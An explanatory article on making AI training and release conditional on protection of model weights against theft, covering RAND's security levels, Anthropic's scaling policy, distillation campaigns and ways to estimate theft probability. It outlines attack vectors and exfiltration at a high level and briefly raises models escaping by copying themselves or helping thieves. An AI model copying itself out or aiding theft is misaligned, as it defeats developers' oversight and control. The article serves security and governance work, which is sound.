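# Making AI Training and Release Depend on Security Against Model Theft

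## What it means to make training and release depend on security

An AI developer makes training and release depend on security when it commits not to build, use or offer a model unless the model's protection against theft meets a stated standard. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that computers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run and alter the model without the developer, who cannot take the copy back. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published the first company policy requiring a developer to stop training if its security was inadequate, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to a similar but looser commitment at a summit in Seoul.

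### What a thief gains

Much of the vocabulary of the subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND singled out the weights because they hold the result of everything costly in AI development, namely computing power, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model from scratch has to pay on that scale. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the architecture, the layout of the network before training, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. These prices are old by now, but theft is attractive because running a model costs so much less than making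 one.

A company that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers send requests and get answers back, so the company can log the requests, block some of them and close the accounts of people who try to misuse the model. The company can do none of this with a stolen copy, because it runs on the thief's computers, where nobody else can see what the model is doing.

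The model's own refusals offer little more protection. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by changing the weights, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can change them again. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic wrote that such safeguards can "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. One per cent of GPT-4's reported cost would be $780,000. Anthropic cited no experiment in the policy to support its judgement about safeguards, but said it would therefore assess the danger of a stolen model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, and ignore whether it refuses requests.

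Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND says that most intrusions by the best-equipped attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Even if a developer notices, closes the hole and changes every password, the thief still has the files and can pass them on. RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps a second, as having "irreversibly leaked" by 2024, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A stolen model's abilities can also grow beyond what the developer measured. Anthropic pointed out that new post-training techniques, which add abilities to a finished model, could later make a stolen copy more dangerous than it was when it was stolen.

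### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

To work out what protection would take, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched for real cases of each method of attack. It identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or using a stolen password. Others involve bribing an employee, placing a spy in a job, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking into a building by force. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers without touching the files.

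Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer may have an excellent firewall and still lose the weights because somebody left a spare copy on a poorly guarded server.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. A system is at a given security level, from SL1 to SL5, if it can be expected to stop the corresponding class of attacker. RAND lists dozens of measures for each level, and each level includes everything the lower levels require.

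| Level | Attacker it should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Staff sign in with more than one proof of identity |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and never on local devices such as laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
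| SL4 | OC4: leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Except in production use, weights stay on a network with no outside connection |

The steps between security levels are uneven. SL2 mostly requires applying good industry practice without gaps. It doesn't cover threats from the developer's own employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, but SL3 does. From there, the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the measures begin to interfere with research. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an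 SL5 system is one for which a developer "could plausibly" make that claim. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a great deal about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A policy that specifies SL4 or SL5 therefore has less expert agreement behind it than one that specifies SL2.

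RAND's researchers still use the scale, but in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) renamed its steps "weight security levels" and added a second scale for research ideas, which are harder to protect because they also exist in conversations and in people's heads. They call their framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. It helps a developer estimate what it would take to keep a given attacker out, and leaves others to decide whether that is worth doing. A security level for weights likewise forbids nothing unless somebody attaches a consequence to falling short of it.

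### The security condition

A security condition is a rule that the developer will not take a given step with a given model unless the protection around the model's weights meets a given standard. The standard may be a security level or a ceiling on the estimated probability of theft. The rule usually covers models that reach a capability threshold. This threshold is a described ability that triggers stricter safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

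The words "in place" refer to the developer's security posture on the day of the decision. A promise to reach SL3 by next year is not a condition, because it doesn't restrict training or release this year. Neither is a promise to "invest in security" as models improve, since the company can keep that promise, fall short of the standard and carry on.

The step that the developer gives up can come at three points in a model's life.

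- **Starting a training run.** The developer does not begin to train a model that it expects to cross the threshold. This is the only version under which the dangerous weights never come into existence. It is also the hardest to apply, because the developer has to predict abilities that it cannot yet test.
- **Continuing, or using the model internally.** The developer tests the model as training goes on and stops if the tests show that it is near the threshold. The same rule can cover internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use a model before or without any public release.
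- **Releasing the model.** The developer may train the model and work with it, but may not offer it to customers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a developer protects its weights at SL2, and its next model will need SL3. Training takes four months and the security work takes nine. If the rule covers only release, the finished model is protected only at SL2 for five months, perhaps while hundreds of employees use it daily. If the rule covers continuing, and tests after two months show that the model is close to the threshold, training stops for seven months, and the developer has to guard a half-trained model. If the rule covers starting, the developer has no new weights to guard during the security work, but the new model isn't finished until month thirteen.

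A rule that covers only release does the least against theft, because the weights are exposed from training onwards. Release still changes the risk. RAND treats training, research, internal use, public access through an interface and installation at another organisation as separate environments, each with its own security needs. Public access lets outsiders send queries from which they could distil an imitation, and installation at another organisation puts the weights on that organisation's premises. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to steal, and RAND excludes such models from its study.

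A capable model with access to the developer's computers might also escape by copying itself to machines outside the company. Anthropic's 2023 policy groups theft and escape together as "containment risks", dangers that arise from merely possessing a model, and its "containment measures" address both. It is clearer to use "containment" only for measures that stop the model itself from reaching other systems or copying itself outside its permitted environment, and "protection against theft" for measures that keep people, including employees, away from the weights. Some defences, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, serve both purposes. The two dangers can also combine. In its early sketch of what much more capable models would need, Anthropic wanted theft to be prohibitively costly for a state even if employees "and the model itself" were helping. The main subject here is theft by people,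 and escape is discussed where it is relevant to theft.

### From a security recommendation to a condition

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post on the company's website, called for strong security but did not name a point at which a developer with weaker security should stop training or releasing models. It recommended protecting frontier models (the most capable of their time) at levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". The main proposal was two-party control, in which no employee has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a colleague for it, for a limited time and with a stated reason. Anthropic wanted this for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, so the proposal covered the period before release as well as after.

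The *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed eight weeks later, on 19 September. Anthropic credited the underlying framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. The policy sorts models into Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are separate from RAND's scale. At the time, the company placed its models at ASL-2. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. In consultation with the RAND team, Anthropic set a security standard for ASL-3 models under which non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights and states should be unable to do so "without significant expense".

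The condition is a commitment to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures we have implemented". Anthropic would test models every time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still some distance below the threshold for dangerous capabilities. After a warning, training could continue if the ASL-3 security was ready. Otherwise, training would pause while staff checked whether the warning was justified. If a model had already passed the threshold unnoticed, the company would lock down access to the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

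Anthropic's original policy firmly barred the company from continuing to train an ASL-3 model without the required security measures, but had no strict rule against starting. It promised the measures "prior to training ASL-3 models", and explained elsewhere that training an ASL-3 model means continuing after the ASL-3 tests have been triggered. The company would also forecast a model's abilities before each run, but it said that these forecasts were not hard commitments. The condition also covered internal use and release, because Anthropic required the security measures for storing the weights at all. It added further safeguards, mainly against misuse, for anyone inside or outside the company who used the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, summed up the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate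 safety and security measures. The company has since rewritten the policy, most recently in the edition that took effect in February 2026.

Governments took up the idea in softer terms. A 2023 UK government paper on frontier AI safety listed among good practices "being prepared to pause development or deployment" if the planned safeguards were missing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

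The Seoul promise therefore covers development as well as deployment, but its full text leaves a lot to the companies (archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others. Companies must assess risks before deployment, but "before and during training" only "as appropriate". Belfield (2025) starts from this passage in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* to ask what companies should disclose at that stage. The text gives security for unreleased weights as one example of a safeguard, but it doesn't specify a level of security. A company that signed at Seoul has accepted a security condition only if its own policy requires protection against theft to be in place before work continues.

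Many companies went on to write such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies. Eleven include measures to secure the weights, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. A policy is counted if it has a clause of the relevant kind, so it could be included in all three counts without having a rule that would stop a training run because the weights were too easy to steal.

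## Why the risk of theft begins in training, not at release

A developer has files worth stealing long before it releases a model. Training a large model takes months, and some of the machines will fail in that time, so the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one after a failure. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it as a model. Early checkpoints produce poor text and are hardly worth stealing, but later ones come close to the finished model.

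### From the first checkpoint to retirement

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The weights are held in the memory of the AI chips, and checkpoints accumulate in nearby storage, often in a cloud company's data centre. The engineers running the job, the storage administrators and the software that manages the machines can access both. The weights are easier to isolate at this stage than later, because no customers are using the model yet and few employees need a partly trained one. The files can be terabytes in size, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to detect. At SL2, the developer encrypts the stored weights and logs every interaction with them.

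A pretrained checkpoint can be dangerous even if it does badly in tests, because a thief can continue training it. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. A thief with enough chips could apply the newer methods to a stolen checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks require the model to run code, so the machines that hold the weights now exchange data with machines running code that nobody has checked. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had considered these training runs and internal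 deployments its highest-risk work, because they can combine a capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened the isolation of code written by its models and added network barriers designed to hold even if one service fails. OpenAI presented these changes mainly as a way to contain its models, but they also obstruct a human intruder who has broken into a training machine.

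Developers test checkpoints for dangerous abilities during training and again at the end. Some of the copies they make for testing would be more useful to a thief than the finished product. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens would do badly on a test of what it knows about them, so OpenAI tests a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". This may have to be a separate variant of the model, and anyone who stole it would have almost no refusals to remove. Evaluators can usually test a model through an interface without receiving its files. Researchers who fine-tune a model or study its internal workings need closer access and are the most likely to want their own copy.

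RAND's rules on copies of model weights become stricter with each level. At SL2, a company may have several untracked copies on its network if every copy meets the SL2 requirements and the company either blocks copies that don't or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a task force on SL5, said without naming companies that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids.

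Once a model works well, the company's own staff start using it. Frontier companies use models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Internal use means the weights also sit on servers that answer staff requests. Most employees need only the model's answers, not access to its weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to work with the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

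The model may also have access to company systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers increasingly rely on their best models for engineering and AI research. A model doing that work needs permission to read code and run programs. Thiergart argued that developers should treat such models as a new kind of insider threat. This matters for theft by people because an intruder who takes control of a model working inside the company also gains whatever access the company has given it.

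Release puts the weights on many more machines, and the developer's safeguards against misuse by customers take full effect. The developer can shut down those machines when it withdraws the model, but the files remain unless somebody deletes them. An archived copy needs no network connection, so it can be the best protected copy, but it can also be the worst protected if everyone has forgotten it. RAND's five environments do not include an archive. A retired model keeps all its capabilities, though it attracts fewer thieves as better models appear.

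### Safeguards that a thief leaves behind

OpenAI's framework describes three arguments a developer might make that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model: the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it, monitoring catches misuse in time, or the company gives access only to people it trusts. All three depend on the user reaching the model through the company. A thief can train the refusals away, run the model where the company cannot monitor it, and use it without an account. Even if these safeguards worked perfectly, they would not reduce the danger from theft.

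The same reasoning weakens the case for concentrating safety checks just before release. That approach makes sense if most of the harm comes from malicious customers or mass use, but a powerful model can endanger the public while the company merely possesses it or uses it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) concludes that testing before deployment "does little to address harms from model theft". A test can show that a model would be dangerous if stolen, but it doesn't make the files harder to steal.

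Theft is one of several risks from internal deployment. METR also warned about catastrophic misuse by employees, and OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that a model with advanced hacking skills could act harmfully on its own during internal development as well as after release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, called internal deployment a key source of benefits and risks, and found that it appeared to lack governance.

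The period before release is difficult to shorten because developers use it for what Maheshwari and colleagues describe as safety testing, evaluation and repeated improvement. A developer that rushes through it gives thieves less time to steal the weights before release, but also offers customers a model that it understands less well. Better security avoids this trade-off by reducing the risk of theft during each month of testing.

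### Seventeen months of exposure

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the theft risk comes before release and how much would remain if the model were never released. Suppose a model's weights become dangerous five months before release. The chance that someone steals them is 2% per month until release, then 3% per month for the twelve months the model is on the market. In reality, these monthly figures would be rough estimates.

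The chance of getting through one month without a theft is 0.98 before release and 0.97 afterwards. To find the chance of getting through several months, multiply the monthly figures together:

- Before release: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% chance of theft.
- Over all 17 months: 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.97¹²) = 37.3% chance of theft.

Now suppose the developer decides at the end of the fifth month not to release the model, but keeps the weights under the same protection for the following year. The chance of theft over the 17 months is 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or 29.1%. Withholding release lowers the risk by 8.2 percentage points, a little over a fifth of the total. The table compares this with other choices, again with invented numbers.

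| What the developer does | Monthly chance, months 1–5 | Monthly chance, months 6–17 | Chance of theft over 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model | 2% | 3% | 37.3% |
| Withholds it and keeps the weights as before | 2% | 2% | 29.1% |
| Halves the monthly chances before training, then releases | 1% | 1.5% | 20.7% |
| Withholds it and moves the weights to offline storage | 2% | 0.5% | 14.9% |
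| Withholds it and deletes every copy after month 5 | 2% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Does not train the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, a developer that improves its security before training and then releases the model runs less risk of theft than one that withholds the model and leaves its security unchanged. Withholding the model helps most if the developer also takes the weights offline or deletes them. Even then, the 9.6% risk from the first five months remains, and only a decision made before those months can reduce it.

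The result depends on how much releasing the model adds to the danger. If the monthly chance of theft rose to 6% after release instead of 3%, the total would be 57.0%, and withholding the model would remove about half of that risk. The calculation also assumes the monthly chances stay constant within each period, whereas a newly discovered software flaw could raise the risk sharply for a few weeks. It counts only theft of the files, so it leaves out a danger that comes mainly with release.

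### What release adds

A released model is probably more exposed. Customers expect answers at any hour, so the servers that hold the weights have to stay online, which limits how far the developer can isolate them. RAND wrote in 2024 that developers could not serve customers at SL5 without further research, and recommended work on specialised hardware that would let them do so. A year later, Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a model could answer requests at all at that level. Developers also offer models through other companies' cloud platforms, and some models run on a customer's own premises, so the safety of the weights depends on those organisations' machines and employees.

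Release also helps attackers decide whether a model is worth the effort of stealing, because they can test it themselves instead of relying on any rumours they have heard.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using the other's answers. Outsiders can do this once they can send questions to the original model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms, often through false accounts.

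According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic later attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges, between April and June 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US policy organisation SCSP.

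The US government made similar accusations in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

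The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and reports from industry partners, but SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts. The agencies' advisory dates DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models involved. According to ITPro, China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

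The existence of the practice is easier to establish, because some researchers have described it openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, published by The Straits Times. One paper from November 2024 describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

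Sources disagree about how much of a model's ability distillation passes to an imitator. Reuters reported that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP adds that one cannot tell from test scores alone how much of a company's progress is its own and how much came from distillation.

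Withholding a model is therefore a much better defence against distillation than against theft of the weights, because outsiders cannot collect answers from a model that they cannot reach. Once a model is public, the developer can close suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers also purchase logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. Anthropic thinks imitations are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, so distillation can spread dangerous abilities too. Still, an imitator has to pay for training and usually gets a weaker model, while someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once.

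Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal, so the important question is whether the model is safe for everyone to have, including the people a security level is supposed to keep out. Security can still matter before publication, because a developer may plan to publish a model and then find during testing that it is too dangerous. Withholding the model then protects the public only if nobody has already taken the weights.

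### Deciding before the run

If the danger begins during training, a developer that wants to avoid it has to decide before training starts. That decision has to rest on a forecast, because the developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer also can't wait for test results before starting the security work. RAND warned that some measures for its higher security levels may take years to put in place, whereas a training run takes months.

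Developers can forecast a planned model's abilities from how abilities grew across their earlier models and from small trial runs that use the same methods. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. The company's main concern was how its models behaved, but small runs can also provide evidence about the abilities a larger run will produce.

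Any such forecast is quite uncertain. In its framework, OpenAI treats even a test of an existing model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A forecast has the same problem, and it also depends on predicting how training will turn out. The cautious approach is to prepare security for the upper end of the forecast. A developer that overestimates its model will spend money on protection it didn't need and may start training later than it had to. If it underestimates the model, it may have dangerous weights on poorly guarded machines, and improving security later won't recover a stolen copy.

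One objection is that forecasts are too unreliable to justify stopping a run, and that a strict rule would block many harmless models. A developer could instead start training, test the checkpoints and stop if the results are worrying. This works if abilities grow slowly enough for the tests to give warning, but it is less reliable if a short period of reinforcement learning increases abilities sharply. A testing schedule based only on computing power might miss such a jump. Anthropic's original policy used effective compute, which also accounts for better methods, although someone still has to estimate how much those methods add. Checkpoint tests are a useful second line of defence, provided the forecast has already given the developer a reason to prepare the necessary security.

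Sometimes a model turns out to be more capable than its developer expected. The developer can then pause training, move the weights, guard them better where they are, or delete them.

Pausing training stops the model from becoming more capable but does not protect the weights that already exist. At the invented rate of 2% a month, the chance of theft during a seven-month pause is 13.2%, compared with 9.6% for the five months before release in the earlier example. A pause helps mainly by making the other measures easier. When nobody is training or using the model, the developer can encrypt the files, take them off the network and withdraw almost everyone's access. If that reduced the monthly chance to 0.2%, the risk over seven months would be 1.4%.

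To keep working on a model, the developer has to strengthen its protection while people are still using it. In August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest capability threshold in its framework, it announced stronger protection and encryption for weights and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. A developer can do this only if it has prepared well enough to put stronger measures in place quickly.

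Of the four responses, only deletion completely ends the risk of theft, but the developer loses everything it spent on the training run. It also has to delete every copy, including backups, test variants and copies researchers made for themselves. The developer can't be sure it has done this unless it knows where all the copies are.

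## Estimating how likely it is that a model will be stolen

A compromise probability is the estimated chance that an attacker obtains a model's weights within a stated period, usually a year. There are too few known thefts of weights to calculate a rate from past cases. Estimators therefore split the chance into parts, look for evidence on each and combine the results.

### Combining the attackers

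An estimator lists the attackers who might want the weights and gives each one two numbers: *a*, the chance that the attacker tries to steal the weights during the year, and *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds against the developer's present security posture. Multiplying them gives *a·s*, the chance that this attacker steals the weights, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *a·s*. If the attackers succeed or fail independently of one another, multiplying 1 − *a·s* across all of them gives the chance that nobody steals the weights. The compromise probability *P* is the remainder:

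P = 1 − ∏(1 − a·s)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together the terms for every attacker". The table applies the formula to three attackers, before and after the developer improves its security. All the inputs are invented.

| Attacker | a | s now | a·s now | s with better security | a·s with better security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.0018 |
| Insiders | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
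| A state | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

- Now: P = 1 − (0.991 × 0.98 × 0.8) = 22.3% a year.
- With better security: P = 1 − (0.9982 × 0.995 × 0.925) = 8.1% a year.

The monthly chance of theft is one minus the twelfth root of the chance of getting through the year without a theft. For the present defences, that is 1 − 0.777^(1/12), or about 2% a month, the rate used for the months before release in the earlier example. Better security lowers it to about 0.7% a month.

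The state accounts for nearly all of this risk. Without it, P would fall from 22.3% to 2.9%, whereas without the criminals and insiders P would fall only to 20%. If the developer improved its defences only against the state, P would be 10.2%, compared with 20.5% if it improved them only against criminals and insiders. The example includes only one state, and with three equally determined and capable states, P would be 50.3%.

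The two numbers for each attacker have to use the same definition of an attempt. Criminals send fraudulent emails to almost every large company, so if one such email counts as an attempt, *a* is close to 1 and *s* is tiny. If only a planned operation against the weights counts, *a* is lower and *s* is higher. Criminals may have little reason to plan such an operation. Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that thieves would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price.

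The yearly chance of theft also depends on how often the attacker tries. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, turned RAND's security levels into probabilities. A developer reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. If the attacker makes one attempt a year, *s* is 5%. If it makes a fresh attempt every two months and each has the same chance of success, *s* is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%.

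### Who will try, and who can succeed

Evidence about *a* comes mostly from what attackers want and are able to do. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations, the standard work of a capable intelligence agency, more than 100 times a year. So whether such a state attacks a given developer depends more on its priorities than on its capacity. The distillation campaigns that American agencies attribute to Chinese companies suggest strong demand for American models' abilities, but collecting a model's answers is much easier than breaking in to steal its files. Dean polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than their colleagues, and the question covered several years and several companies, so the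 result doesn't give a value of *a* for one developer in one year.

The most detailed public evidence about *s* is a table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which scores all 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
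|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

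A 5 in this table does not imply that *s* is 0.8 or more. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company at SL1, so a developer with better defences should do better. It also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. RAND used the scores mainly to decide which security measures belong at which level.

The scores are also least certain for states, where the formula most depends on them, because the experts agreed much less about states than about the three weaker classes of attacker. RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and its score for each attack describes whichever of them is best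 at that attack, so the table doesn't give separate figures for criminals and insiders.

Estimating *s* also requires knowing how good the developer's defences are, and developers publish little about this. Thiergart guessed in his 2025 talk that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and noted that nobody states this publicly. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at the equivalent of SL2 in December 2024. Both are outsiders' impressions, and a developer estimating its own risk should be able to assess its defences more accurately.

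### From single steps to a whole theft

An attack path is a sequence of steps that leads an attacker to the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has two paths. In the first, it deceives an employee (0.8 probability of success), moves from that employee's account to the servers that hold the weights (0.5), and copies the files out unnoticed (0.5). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 20% chance of success. In the second, it recruits an administrator (0.5), who gets the files out (0.5), which gives 25%. If the paths are independent and the state tries both, the chance that at least one succeeds, *s*, is 1 − (0.8 × 0.75), or 40%, the figure in the first example.

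A strict limit on outgoing data would help more than better training against fraudulent emails, because both paths end with copying the files out. If the limit reduced the chance of that last step from 0.5 to 0.17, *s* would fall to about 15%. The training would affect only the first path, and even if it removed that path entirely, *s* would still be 25%.

An estimator can fill in such steps with structured expert elicitation. In a Delphi study, a common form of it, experts give their estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They usually give a range as well as a best guess. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong essay, cites a standard textbook for the view that people estimate better when they judge the parts of a problem than when they judge only the total. It adds that the supporting studies are old and may not apply to models of AI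 risk.

A Monte Carlo simulation then shows how the experts' uncertainty affects P. A computer draws a value for each input from the experts' ranges, calculates P, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of probabilities, which can be very wide. In the first example, if the experts can say only that the state's *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and its *s* between 0.2 and 0.6, P could be anywhere from 6.8% to 49.5%.

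Comparisons between defences are more reliable than the probabilities themselves. The better security in the first example cuts P from 10.7% to 3.7% if the state's *a* is 0.2, and from 34.0% to 12.6% if it is 0.8. Both cuts remove a little under two-thirds of the risk. An estimator who doesn't know whether the risk is 11% or 34% can therefore still tell the developer that the improvement is worth making. Applying a rule that caps the risk, however, requires an estimate of the probability itself.

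### Published models

Few quantitative models of weight theft have been published, and the most relevant one covers only the last step. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that an attacker has already reached unencrypted weights on a server and must send them out over the network without the developer noticing. If the transfer takes *T* days and the developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing it each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The paper found that compressing the files first could reduce the transfer from months to days.

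They assumed that *p* was 0.1%, a value they call "highly situational". At that rate, a 100-day transfer succeeds 90.5% of the time and a ten-day transfer 99.0% of the time, so speed makes little difference. If the developer had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the figures would be 36.6% and 90.4%, and compression would matter a great deal. Their model leaves out the original break-in and any insider who can carry the files away on a device. It also assumes that transferring data faster doesn't make an attacker easier to notice. The result could be used for one step in an attack path, but it isn't an estimate of *s*, let alone of P.

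Models of complete attacks exist for other cyber risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of how criminals and others might use AI in cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The estimates come from a Delphi study and from language models simulating experts. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to use Monte Carlo simulation to combine the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the resulting damage. The same method would suit weight theft, but the estimates would not apply, because attacking an ordinary company's systems differs from removing terabytes of closely guarded files.

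### Testing the defences

A developer can also pay specialists to attack it, which is called a penetration test. A successful attack is very informative because it reveals a working attack path. Failed attempts are less informative. If ten independent attempts all fail, *s* could still be as high as 26%, since an attacker with that chance of success would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

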